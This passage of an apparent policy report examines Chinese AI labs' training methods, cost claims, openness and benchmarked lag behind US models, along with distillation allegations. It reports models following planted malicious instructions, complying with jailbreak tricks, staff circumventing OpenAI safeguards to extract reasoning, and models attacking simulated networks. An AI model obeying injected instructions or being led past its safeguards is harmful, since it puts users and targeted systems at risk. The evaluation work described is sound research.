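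DeepSeek calculated for V4 that one gigabyte per second of link speed is enough to hide the communication for about 6.1 trillion operations per second, and that extra speed beyond that point brings little benefit. A slow link was therefore a weaker obstacle than BIS had probably hoped when it wrote the 2022 rule. BIS had already switched its criterion to processing performance in October 2023, more than a year before the V3 report explained how DeepSeek had coped with slow links.

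Group-relative reinforcement learning saves memory in post-training by comparing each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem and two are correct. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer is 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. Training then makes answers like the correct ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on the size of each adjustment to keep training stable. The older standard method needs a second network, often as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an answer should score. The group average replaces that network, and *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) lists the large saving in chip memory among DeepSeek's main contributions.

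For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, each with group-relative learning, and then trained one final model to match the outputs of more than ten specialists. DeepSeek calls the last step "on-policy distillation". The specialists are DeepSeek's own models, so an analyst who searches Chinese papers for "distillation" will find much that is unrelated to copying American models.

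Sparse attention reduces the computation needed for long texts. Ordinary attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling a text's length takes about four times the computation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a method in which a small network first scores all the earlier tokens, using relatively little computation, and the main attention then uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores. Near the end of a text of 128,000 tokens, this cuts the main attention's computation about 60-fold. The total reduction is smaller because the small network still has to score every earlier token.

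DeepSeek added this to an existing model instead of training a new one. It taught the small network to imitate the pattern of full attention, then continued training the whole model on about 944 billion tokens, roughly 6 percent of what it had used for V3. Outside testers found no loss on long texts, and on one test an experimental version scored four points higher than its predecessor. V4 applies the same selection to entries it has already merged, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of V3.2's operations for each new token, although it is the larger model.

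Linear attention replaces the growing store with a summary of fixed size, so memory use no longer grows with the text. In Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention, the model checks what the summary already holds for a new token, compares that with the new information and writes in only the difference, while older material gradually fades. Because a fixed summary cannot hold everything, Moonshot kept one layer of full attention for every three linear ones, a ratio it found to be the best compromise, according to *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026).

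Some other developers have tested such claims. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that when its developer replaced the linear method from Alibaba's Qwen3-Next with Moonshot's in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, mathematics scores rose by about 2 to 6 percentage points. The developer then adopted Moonshot's method for its own model, which is better evidence for the method than Moonshot's own published results.

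### Checking DeepSeek-V3's figures

DeepSeek put unusually complete figures in the V3 report, so an outsider can check them against each other. It counted the work in GPU hours, each of which is one chip running for one hour:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
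| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The check starts from the model. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters that each token uses count towards training compute. V3 uses 37 billion, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The 2.664 million hours of pre-training come to about 9.6 × 10⁹ seconds. Dividing the operations by the seconds gives 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip. The H800 matches the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, with a peak of just under 10¹⁵, so DeepSeek got about 35 percent of the peak, which is ordinary for a large training run.

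V3 did most of its multiplication in FP8, for which the chips' peak speed is twice the 16-bit peak, and DeepSeek reached only about 17 percent of that higher peak. The formula also leaves out some of the work of attention, so the true rates were somewhat higher. Neither correction makes the claimed GPU-hours implausibly low. A claim of 500,000 GPU-hours would not have been credible, because each chip would have had to run at nearly twice its 16-bit peak.

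The 2.664 million chip-hours are also consistent with the report's pre-training time of less than two months, since they would take 54 days on the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used.

This agreement shows that the stated hours are enough for the stated work, but not that DeepSeek stated the right amount of work. If it had trained V3 on 29.6 trillion tokens for 5.3 million hours, the chips would have run at the same 35 percent and the figures would have agreed just as well. Amodei's point that outsiders cannot verify a token count therefore applies to the cost too. The Energy Department's laboratories, or any agency with its own chips, could reduce the uncertainty by training smaller models with the published recipe and measuring how much text they need to reach a given quality.

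The $5.6 million figure assumes an hourly price. At $4 an hour, the same run would have cost $11 million. But $5.6 million was plausible for its time. The Congressional Research Service's *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares it with an estimate of $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out 21 months before V3. If costs fall fourfold each year, as Amodei guessed, a model of GPT-4's quality would have cost about $7 million when V3 came out.

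DeepSeek did not publish the cost of R1 until September 2025, when a version of its R1 paper appeared in Nature. It reported $294,000, using 512 H800 chips at the same $2 an hour per chip. That covers only the additional training that turned the V3 base model into a reasoning model. Including V3, R1 cost about $5.9 million by DeepSeek's method of counting. The $294,000 is within the range Amodei gave for this stage eight months earlier.

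### What the cost figures leave out

DeepSeek wrote in the V3 report that the $5.6 million covered only the official training run and excluded "prior research and ablation experiments". Ablation experiments are trial runs that test one design choice at a time. Many people quoted the figure without mentioning the exclusion, and US agencies have since called the figure misleading. The report does not give the number of trial runs or how many failed. The two FP8 tests, at a trillion tokens each, must have been a small part of them.

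The table also leaves out at least one model that DeepSeek used. During post-training, V3 learned reasoning from the answers of an early R1-series model, and the 5,000 hours for that stage do not include training that model.

A rental price doesn't show what the company owns. The Congressional Research Service notes that buying the chips would have cost tens of millions of dollars. The report would describe the run on 2,048 chips the same way whether DeepSeek had no others or had the 50,000 that Amodei mentioned. The rental figure also leaves out salaries, which matter because a laboratory that gets more out of each chip through better engineering is partly replacing chips with engineers.

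DeepSeek is much vaguer about its training data than about its architecture. It says that V4's training text came to more than 32 trillion tokens and included mathematics, code, web pages and long documents such as scientific papers, but it does not name the sources or give their proportions. It also says that it filters mass-produced machine text out of its web data, but not how much of the remaining text came from other companies' models, which a later section discusses. Outsiders cannot settle that question by examining the released parameters, because they do not include a record of the training data.

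Methods that a laboratory holds back are the hardest to detect. DeepSeek released V3's parameters and the code for running it, but not its training code or complete data. If someone follows the published method and gets a worse model, DeepSeek may have left out a step, or they may have made a mistake. DeepSeek does disclose some problems, though. The V4 report describes sudden jumps in the training loss that restarting from an earlier point did not fix, and two fixes that worked for reasons DeepSeek could not fully explain.

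The calculation is also becoming less informative, because it covers only pre-training. Post-training took 0.2 percent of the chip hours in V3's table. For V3.2, a year later, DeepSeek reported spending more than 10 percent of the pre-training cost on post-training. Outsiders have no simple formula for estimating the cost of post-training, which depends on how many practice answers the model generates and how long they are.

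### Whether the laboratories are publishing less

Chinese laboratories started out very open. In an analysis of 2025, Stanford researchers counted more than a dozen Chinese organizations that openly published strong models, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. Even Baidu, whose chief executive had argued for closed models, opened its Ernie 4.5 models that June.

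Alibaba, whose Qwen models are the most widely downloaded, has since alternated between open and closed releases. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) dates its shift toward closed models to September 2025, when the company released Qwen3-Max without its parameters. Around the beginning of April 2026, Alibaba released three more closed models within three days. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* reports that Z.ai also kept its GLM-5-Turbo closed. It attributes the trend to Chinese developers attracting far less investment than American ones and having to earn more from customers.

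Thorbecke warned that same month, in *Why China can’t quit ‘open’ AI*, against treating Alibaba as typical, and events that summer supported the warning. Z.ai openly released GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot openly released Kimi K3 in July. In August even Alibaba announced that it would publish the parameters of its new flagship, Qwen3.8-Max (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). Then on 16 November it launched its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, without publishing its parameters (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Alibaba's reversals show how quickly an agency could lose access to a model family it was used to downloading, though one company's decisions do not amount to a national trend.

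Kimi K3 shows what analysts would lose if Chinese companies stopped releasing their models. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July and released its parameters and configuration file ten days later. From that file, *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that K3 has 93 layers, 69 with linear attention and 24 with full attention, and 896 experts, of which 16 process each token. K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. The file does not give the number of pre-training tokens, but an analyst can work out that every 10 trillion would take about 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice the compute used for all of V3's pre-training. Alibaba says Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, but outsiders have no configuration file to check this against.

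Chinese laboratories are still publishing papers on their methods, including *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) and *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) in the summer of 2026. Moonshot issued a report on K3 that surveys such as *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) already cite. DeepSeek's V4 report is more than 50 pages long and comes with working code for the new attention layers. Laboratories may still be keeping their best ideas to themselves, and outsiders cannot know how many.

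The clearest decline is in what DeepSeek discloses about its computing power. The V3 report had a section on the cluster and a table of costs. In the V4 report's chapters on infrastructure and pre-training, DeepSeek does not state which chips it trained on, how many it had or how long they ran. The total computation can still be worked out, because V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens. That comes to about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the figure for V3. On H800s running at the same rate as for V3, the training would take 7.9 million GPU-hours and cost about $16 million. With only the 2,048 H800s used for V3, it would take more than five months, so DeepSeek probably had more chips, or better ones.

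Legal risk may be one reason DeepSeek has not published an inventory of its chips. The Congressional Research Service mentions reports that the White House and the FBI were looking into whether the company had bought restricted chips through Singapore.

The papers still contain clues about hardware and scale. DeepSeek estimated V3.2's running costs from its actual service on H800s, so it was still using those chips in 2025. It tested V4's communication software on Huawei's Ascend chips as well as Nvidia's. This shows that it is preparing to run models on Chinese hardware, but not that it trained V4 on that hardware. DeepSeek also says a single cluster can run hundreds of thousands of simulated computers at once for V4 to practice on, which suggests a large post-training operation.

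Beijing could order an end to much of this disclosure. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the government has not yet decided how to balance encouraging open source with security and control. President Xi called for both in a July 2026 speech, though some observers took his support for open source as settled policy.

### Who reads the papers in Washington

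DeepSeek writes its main technical reports in English, so American officials can read them without translation. Mistakes in the Congressional Research Service's July 2025 brief on DeepSeek suggest that understanding the technical content is harder. The brief's short descriptions of DualPipe, FP8 and group-relative learning are broadly right, but it states that mixture-of-experts reduces the memory needed for training, although the chips still have to hold every expert. It also tells Congress that the V3 report credits "engineering optimizations" for the low cost while "leaving out precise explanations", but the report explains them at length, down to how many numbers share a scale and how many processing units handle communication. The brief attributes doubts about the $5.6 million figure to "some analysts", although DeepSeek itself had stated the main costs it excluded, and it does not check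 the figure against the size of the model.

The brief is only about two pages long and was written for lawmakers. Specialists at CAISI or the Energy Department may have done the arithmetic within days of V3's release, but if so, it had no visible effect on the discussion a month later, when a senator was asking reporters whether DeepSeek was as powerful as it claimed.

The language barrier matters more for sources other than the papers, such as government plans, job advertisements, tenders for data centers and company announcements. Alibaba, for instance, used a WeChat account to announce the open release of a smaller Qwen3.8 model. The CIA's Open Source Enterprise collects and translates foreign publications for the government, but it does not publish a list of what it covers, so outsiders cannot tell how much Chinese AI material it processes or how fast. Congress relies at least partly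 on translations by universities. Chan's testimony links to translations of China's 2017 AI plan and its more recent "AI Plus" policy by Stanford's DigiChina project and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

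## Measuring how far Chinese models trail American ones

CAISI has published tests of Chinese models since September 2025. In 2026, its estimates of how far they trail American models ranged from about four months in cybersecurity to about eight months overall. Much of that range comes from the choice of tests.

### How CAISI converts test scores into months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Percentages from different benchmarks are hard to combine, because 60 percent on a hard one may take more ability than 90 percent on an easy one. To address this in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) adapted item response theory, which estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. CAISI treated the AI models as the students and the benchmark tasks as the questions.

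Each model has a capability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. It succeeds 73 percent of the time if its capability is 1 higher than the difficulty, and 27 percent of the time if it is 1 lower. Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so CAISI looked for the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

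The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. A given difference in capability therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI publishes capability on a scale like chess Elo ratings, where every 400 points multiply the odds by ten.

CAISI gave equal weight to five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It also weighted the benchmarks within each domain equally. Weighting domains equally stops one from dominating just because it has many benchmarks, but it gives some single benchmarks a lot of influence. CAISI tested V4 Pro on three mathematics benchmarks but only one abstract reasoning benchmark, so that one counted as much as the other three combined.

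Two of the nine benchmarks used to evaluate V4 Pro were held out, meaning their tasks are not public. If a task is on the web, a developer may have trained on the answer, by accident or on purpose, so a high score may reflect memory. One held-out benchmark was PortBench, which CAISI built to test whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. The other was part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation calls that part "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen it.

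To convert points into months, CAISI plots each model's capability against its release date. It fits one straight line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones. A model counts as leading if it scored higher than every earlier model from its country. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines. A simpler check is to find an American model that scored about the same as a Chinese one and count the months between their releases.

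### The DeepSeek V4 Pro results

CAISI published its results on 1 May 2026, a week after DeepSeek released V4. It judged V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. The trend lines also showed a lag of roughly eight months.

| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
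| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (held out) | Software | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Sciences | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Sciences | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
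| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Overall capability score | | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 460 points more than V4 Pro. On this scale, its odds of solving a given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time (odds of 14 to 1). If V4 Pro solves a task one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61 percent of the time.

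The difference looks smaller on a whole benchmark. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent and V4 Pro scored 46 percent, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were only about four times as high. One reason is that a benchmark includes tasks that both models nearly always solve and tasks that neither can, which brings their averages closer together. The single score also combines uneven results. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but did far worse in cybersecurity, so its lag would be shorter if CAISI gave mathematics more weight.

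CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a margin of error of 28 points either way. If the American frontier rose by about 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, 28 points equal about two weeks of progress. This margin covers statistical noise but not the choice of benchmarks, which matters much more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. Switching from DeepSeek's benchmarks to CAISI's therefore lengthens the lag from about two months to eight.

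Developers have a reason to report the benchmarks on which their models do well. CAISI says it committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to check that it had set the model up correctly.

The measured gap between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 depends heavily on the software test used. V4 Pro came within 5 points of Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, which uses real problems from public code repositories, but was 16 points behind on PortBench. DeepSeek may have trained on some of the public problems or on many similar ones. V4 Pro may also be further behind at rewriting a whole program, as PortBench requires, than at fixing a bug.

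Evidence of memorization is more direct for a later Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The security firm Irregular tested whether the model could find vulnerabilities in open-source code. Code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. American models train on public code too, so this is a reason to distrust public tests for both countries' models. Max Fenkell of the data company Scale AI made the same argument for held-out tests when discussing a chemistry benchmark his company had developed with the center, in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

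### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts its overall capability at about the level of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability at about the level of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Those dates imply a lag of about six months overall and four months in hacking. Z.ai had placed the model's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on PortBench, compared with 60 percent for the older Opus 4.6.

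GLM-5.2's overall lag behind American models was two months shorter than V4 Pro's, probably partly because of some real progress in cybersecurity and partly because CAISI changed its tests. For GLM-5.2, CAISI left out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and added a new hacking benchmark. On the seven tests outside cybersecurity that both models took, their scores were within about two points of each other. On the older hacking benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent and V4 Pro scored 32 percent.

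The new benchmark, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns partial credit for each step, from crashing the program to the most severe outcome, running arbitrary code on the target.

CAISI used ExploitBench again when it tested Kimi K3 with the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), its British counterpart. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 scored 32.2 percent, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models and 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2. K3 never ran arbitrary code, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

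The institutes also tested K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack takes 32 steps, and the institutes estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once it has access. The simulated network had no defenders, and K3 was not penalized for setting off alarms.

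These results show a large gap but are hard to convert into a lag in months. UK AISI and CAISI warn that K3's overall hacking score comes from ExploitBench alone, which gives it a wider margin of error than other models' scores. Small differences in set-up may also affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24.4 percent in the joint one, a few weeks apart.

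Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back its weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reported that NIST later called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and estimated that it was around four months behind the leading American systems.

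In its November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee cited NIST's first judgment and argued that nobody could still assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity. That claim is consistent with Chinese models still trailing by four months in cybersecurity.

The committee also relied on an Anthropic test that compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, an American model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Chance could easily produce a difference of six. Mythos Preview dates from April 2026, so this result also suggests a lag of about four months on this kind of task. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and favors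 restrictions on Chinese developers, so the test is worth repeating, but its result agrees with NIST's estimate.

GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview but still trailed the newest American models. The Straits Times reported that in Irregular's tests of longer attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical set.

### Other estimates of the lag

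In July 2026, UK AISI made its own estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, and ten attempts at The Last Ones, a simulated network. It then looked for the American model with the most similar results. GLM-5.2 lagged by four months on the short tasks and just under seven on the simulated network. UK AISI treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

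| Chinese model | Tester | What the tests covered | Closest American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Four domains | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cybersecurity | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
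| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The two institutes used different hacking tasks and still matched GLM-5.2 with the same American model, which makes the four-month figure more credible. Other testers have found smaller gaps. The essay *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports that GLM-5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, did better than Opus 4.6 on ten private scenarios that a security company built from vulnerabilities it had found, including one at a major American bank. Ten scenarios are too few to outweigh the institutes' results, but they show that a Chinese model can lead on some realistic work while trailing on average.

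Artificial Analysis, a private benchmarking company, combines nine tests, including coding, science questions and long documents, into one Intelligence Index. Its *GLM-5.3 (max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives GLM-5.3 a score of 60 on version 4.1.1 of the index and ranks it eighth among 181 models. The same company ranked Kimi K3 third in July, according to The Korea Times, although K3 scored less than half as much as the leading American models on ExploitBench that month. Ranks are a poor measure of the distance between models, so K3's later fall does not show how far ahead the newer American models were.

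Testers also disagree about whether the lag is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out in May that CAISI's chart showed the gap widening, while the Artificial Analysis index showed it roughly constant. UK AISI found that the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed, from between six and ten months through most of 2025 to between four and seven months. CAISI, Artificial Analysis and UK AISI test different things, so all three could be right.

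The timing of American releases also affects the trend. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. The institute pointed out that a comparison that matches GLM-5.2 with a February model does not show how long a Chinese developer will take to repeat those jumps. Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3 gives a partial answer, because Z.ai's model matched Mythos Preview on one benchmark about four months after Mythos Preview appeared.

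*Red Lines*, a 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts the lag at 3 to 12 months, according to a Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). That range is wide enough to include nearly all the other estimates. Officials could use it for general policy, but the defenders of a power grid could not learn from it how long they have before anyone can download today's best hacking tools.

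### Criticisms of CAISI's evaluations

Some of CAISI's most important tests are private, so outsiders cannot check the tasks or the scoring, but publishing the tests would let developers train on them. CAISI has published its formula, the weights, the scores on each benchmark and a short description of PortBench. In May it promised a longer description.

The private tests account for a good part of the measured gap, but not all of it. V4 Pro was close to Opus 4.6 or ahead of it on the six public tests of science, mathematics and bug-fixing, but it was 14 points behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI adapted from public hacking challenges.

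The cost comparisons have a weaker basis. In September 2025, CAISI compared DeepSeek's V3.1 with several American models, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* pointed out that this conclusion depended on one American model, the relatively small GPT-5-mini. CAISI said it chose GPT-5-mini because its performance was similar to V3.1's, which made the comparison more meaningful.

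In May 2026, CAISI again compared costs against a single American model, but this time it explained its choice. It excluded every American model that did much worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more. The rule is reasonable for a customer who wants the cheapest model of a given quality. But because it excludes expensive American models, the result cannot show how much cheaper V4 Pro is than those models.

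UK AISI instead compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. The two models did about equally well on the short hacking tasks, although V4 Pro got less far in the simulated network. So V4 Pro can look slightly cheaper than an American model or about 70 times cheaper, depending on which American model the tester picks.

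CAISI also has an institutional interest in the results. It is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American technology and runs the export controls. NIST lists helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards among CAISI's duties. When the first DeepSeek evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The Decoder wrote that the center probably has a political agenda.

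It is not obvious which result the department would prefer, because a long lag makes American companies look good and the chip controls look effective, while a short one is a better argument for tightening the controls. CAISI has published criticism of Chinese models, but also findings that do not suit a campaign against them. In 2025 it found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their work, and that the model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick. A year later it reported that none of the publicly known attacks it tried could hijack GLM-5.2, and that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its American counterpart. The agreement with UK AISI on cybersecurity is better protection against bias, though the two institutes are partners and sometimes test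 together.

The way testers run the models can also change the results. CAISI switched off the outer safety filters on the American models so that refusals would not lower their scores. This is right for measuring what American developers can build, but ordinary customers get a more restricted model, which has a smaller lead over Chinese models. For the mathematics tests, CAISI also used a special prompt from Z.ai. Scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it, which is more than the difference between most of the models in those tests.

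UK AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open-weight models because it did not tune its methods to get the most out of them. Token limits may also lead tests to underestimate these models. GLM-5.3 wrote 170 million tokens in the Artificial Analysis tests, compared with a median of 72 million for similar models. If other Chinese models are as wordy, a fixed token limit would stop them earlier in a task than their rivals, even though their tokens are cheap.

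### What the tests leave out

CAISI published its first results for V4 Pro and Kimi K3 a week after each model's release. Its fuller assessment of GLM-5.2 took a month; CAISI (2026) finished it on 8 July and published it on 17 July. According to Huxiu, *Red Lines* proposes that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major release. This would help companies decide whether to use a model, but it would not reveal models still in training.

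Closed Chinese models are a growing problem for testers. CAISI downloaded the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and ran the model on cloud servers it controlled. Nobody outside Alibaba can do that with Qwen4-Max. Testers would have to send each task to Alibaba's computers, where the company could record it, and a held-out test would not stay secret for long. Hosting also limited the joint test of Kimi K3, which took place before Moonshot had released the weights. The institutes ran only some of their usual tests.

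Unreleased American models can also distort the measured lag, because CAISI counts from release dates. If an American company holds a finished model for three months while a Chinese company releases its own immediately, the lag between releases will be three months shorter than the lag between the laboratories. Release delays vary from model to model in both countries, so a single correction would not fix this.

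Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training, since the two share a base model. It also reports that GLM-5.3's scores on exploitation benchmarks more than doubled. The scores alone cannot show whether that gain came from more computing power, better training tasks or distillation.

The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than at general tasks. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so answers copied from Claude would contain little on the subject. But a model trained without copied answers would show the same pattern if its developer had put little effort into teaching it to hack. Investigators would need evidence from the training itself or from the American companies' logs to tell these explanations apart.

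## What agencies know about distillation from American models

The best evidence of distillation is in the logs of the American companies whose models were distilled, and US agencies depend largely on those companies to share it. Chinese companies have clearly distilled American models on a large scale. It is far less certain how much this improved their own models, although officials now speak of it as settled.

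### How the allegations grew

In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people who appeared to be linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API (the interface that lets other software send requests to a model), according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). After DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

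In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (the Chinese Communist Party) judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had built its model partly by distilling American ones. Its evidence came from American AI companies, whose executives told the committee they had "high confidence" in the claim. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and had used its models to grade answers and filter training data. It also said that the reasoning and phrasing of DeepSeek's R1 resembled those of OpenAI's models. The committee did not count the requests and mentioned only "dozens of accounts" that DeepSeek staff had bought under aliases. It called the distillation "unlawful", but the rule it quoted came from OpenAI's terms of use.

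A Chinese model's resemblance to an American one is weak evidence of distillation by itself. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* calls distillation "clearly critical" to DeepSeek's success, partly because DeepSeek's model often identified itself as ChatGPT. But people have posted ChatGPT conversations online since 2022, so a model can pick up the name from ordinary web pages.

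Anthropic published much larger numbers on 23 February 2026. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers. OpenAI told the House committee that month of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distill American models, Defense One (2026) reported. Google also described an attack that month on its Gemini model that involved 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare.

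On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House's OSTP, wrote in a memo that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mainly in China, that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He named no companies and did not describe the information. But the next day, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the State Department told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic had named the same three companies in February. The government may have had its own evidence against them, but the overlap suggests that it relied at least partly on Anthropic's.

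The memo's claims about what distillation achieves were more modest than those in some later statements. According to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*, Kratsios wrote that the resulting models match American ones on selected benchmarks at a much lower cost. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* reported that he conceded they do not reproduce the originals' full capabilities.

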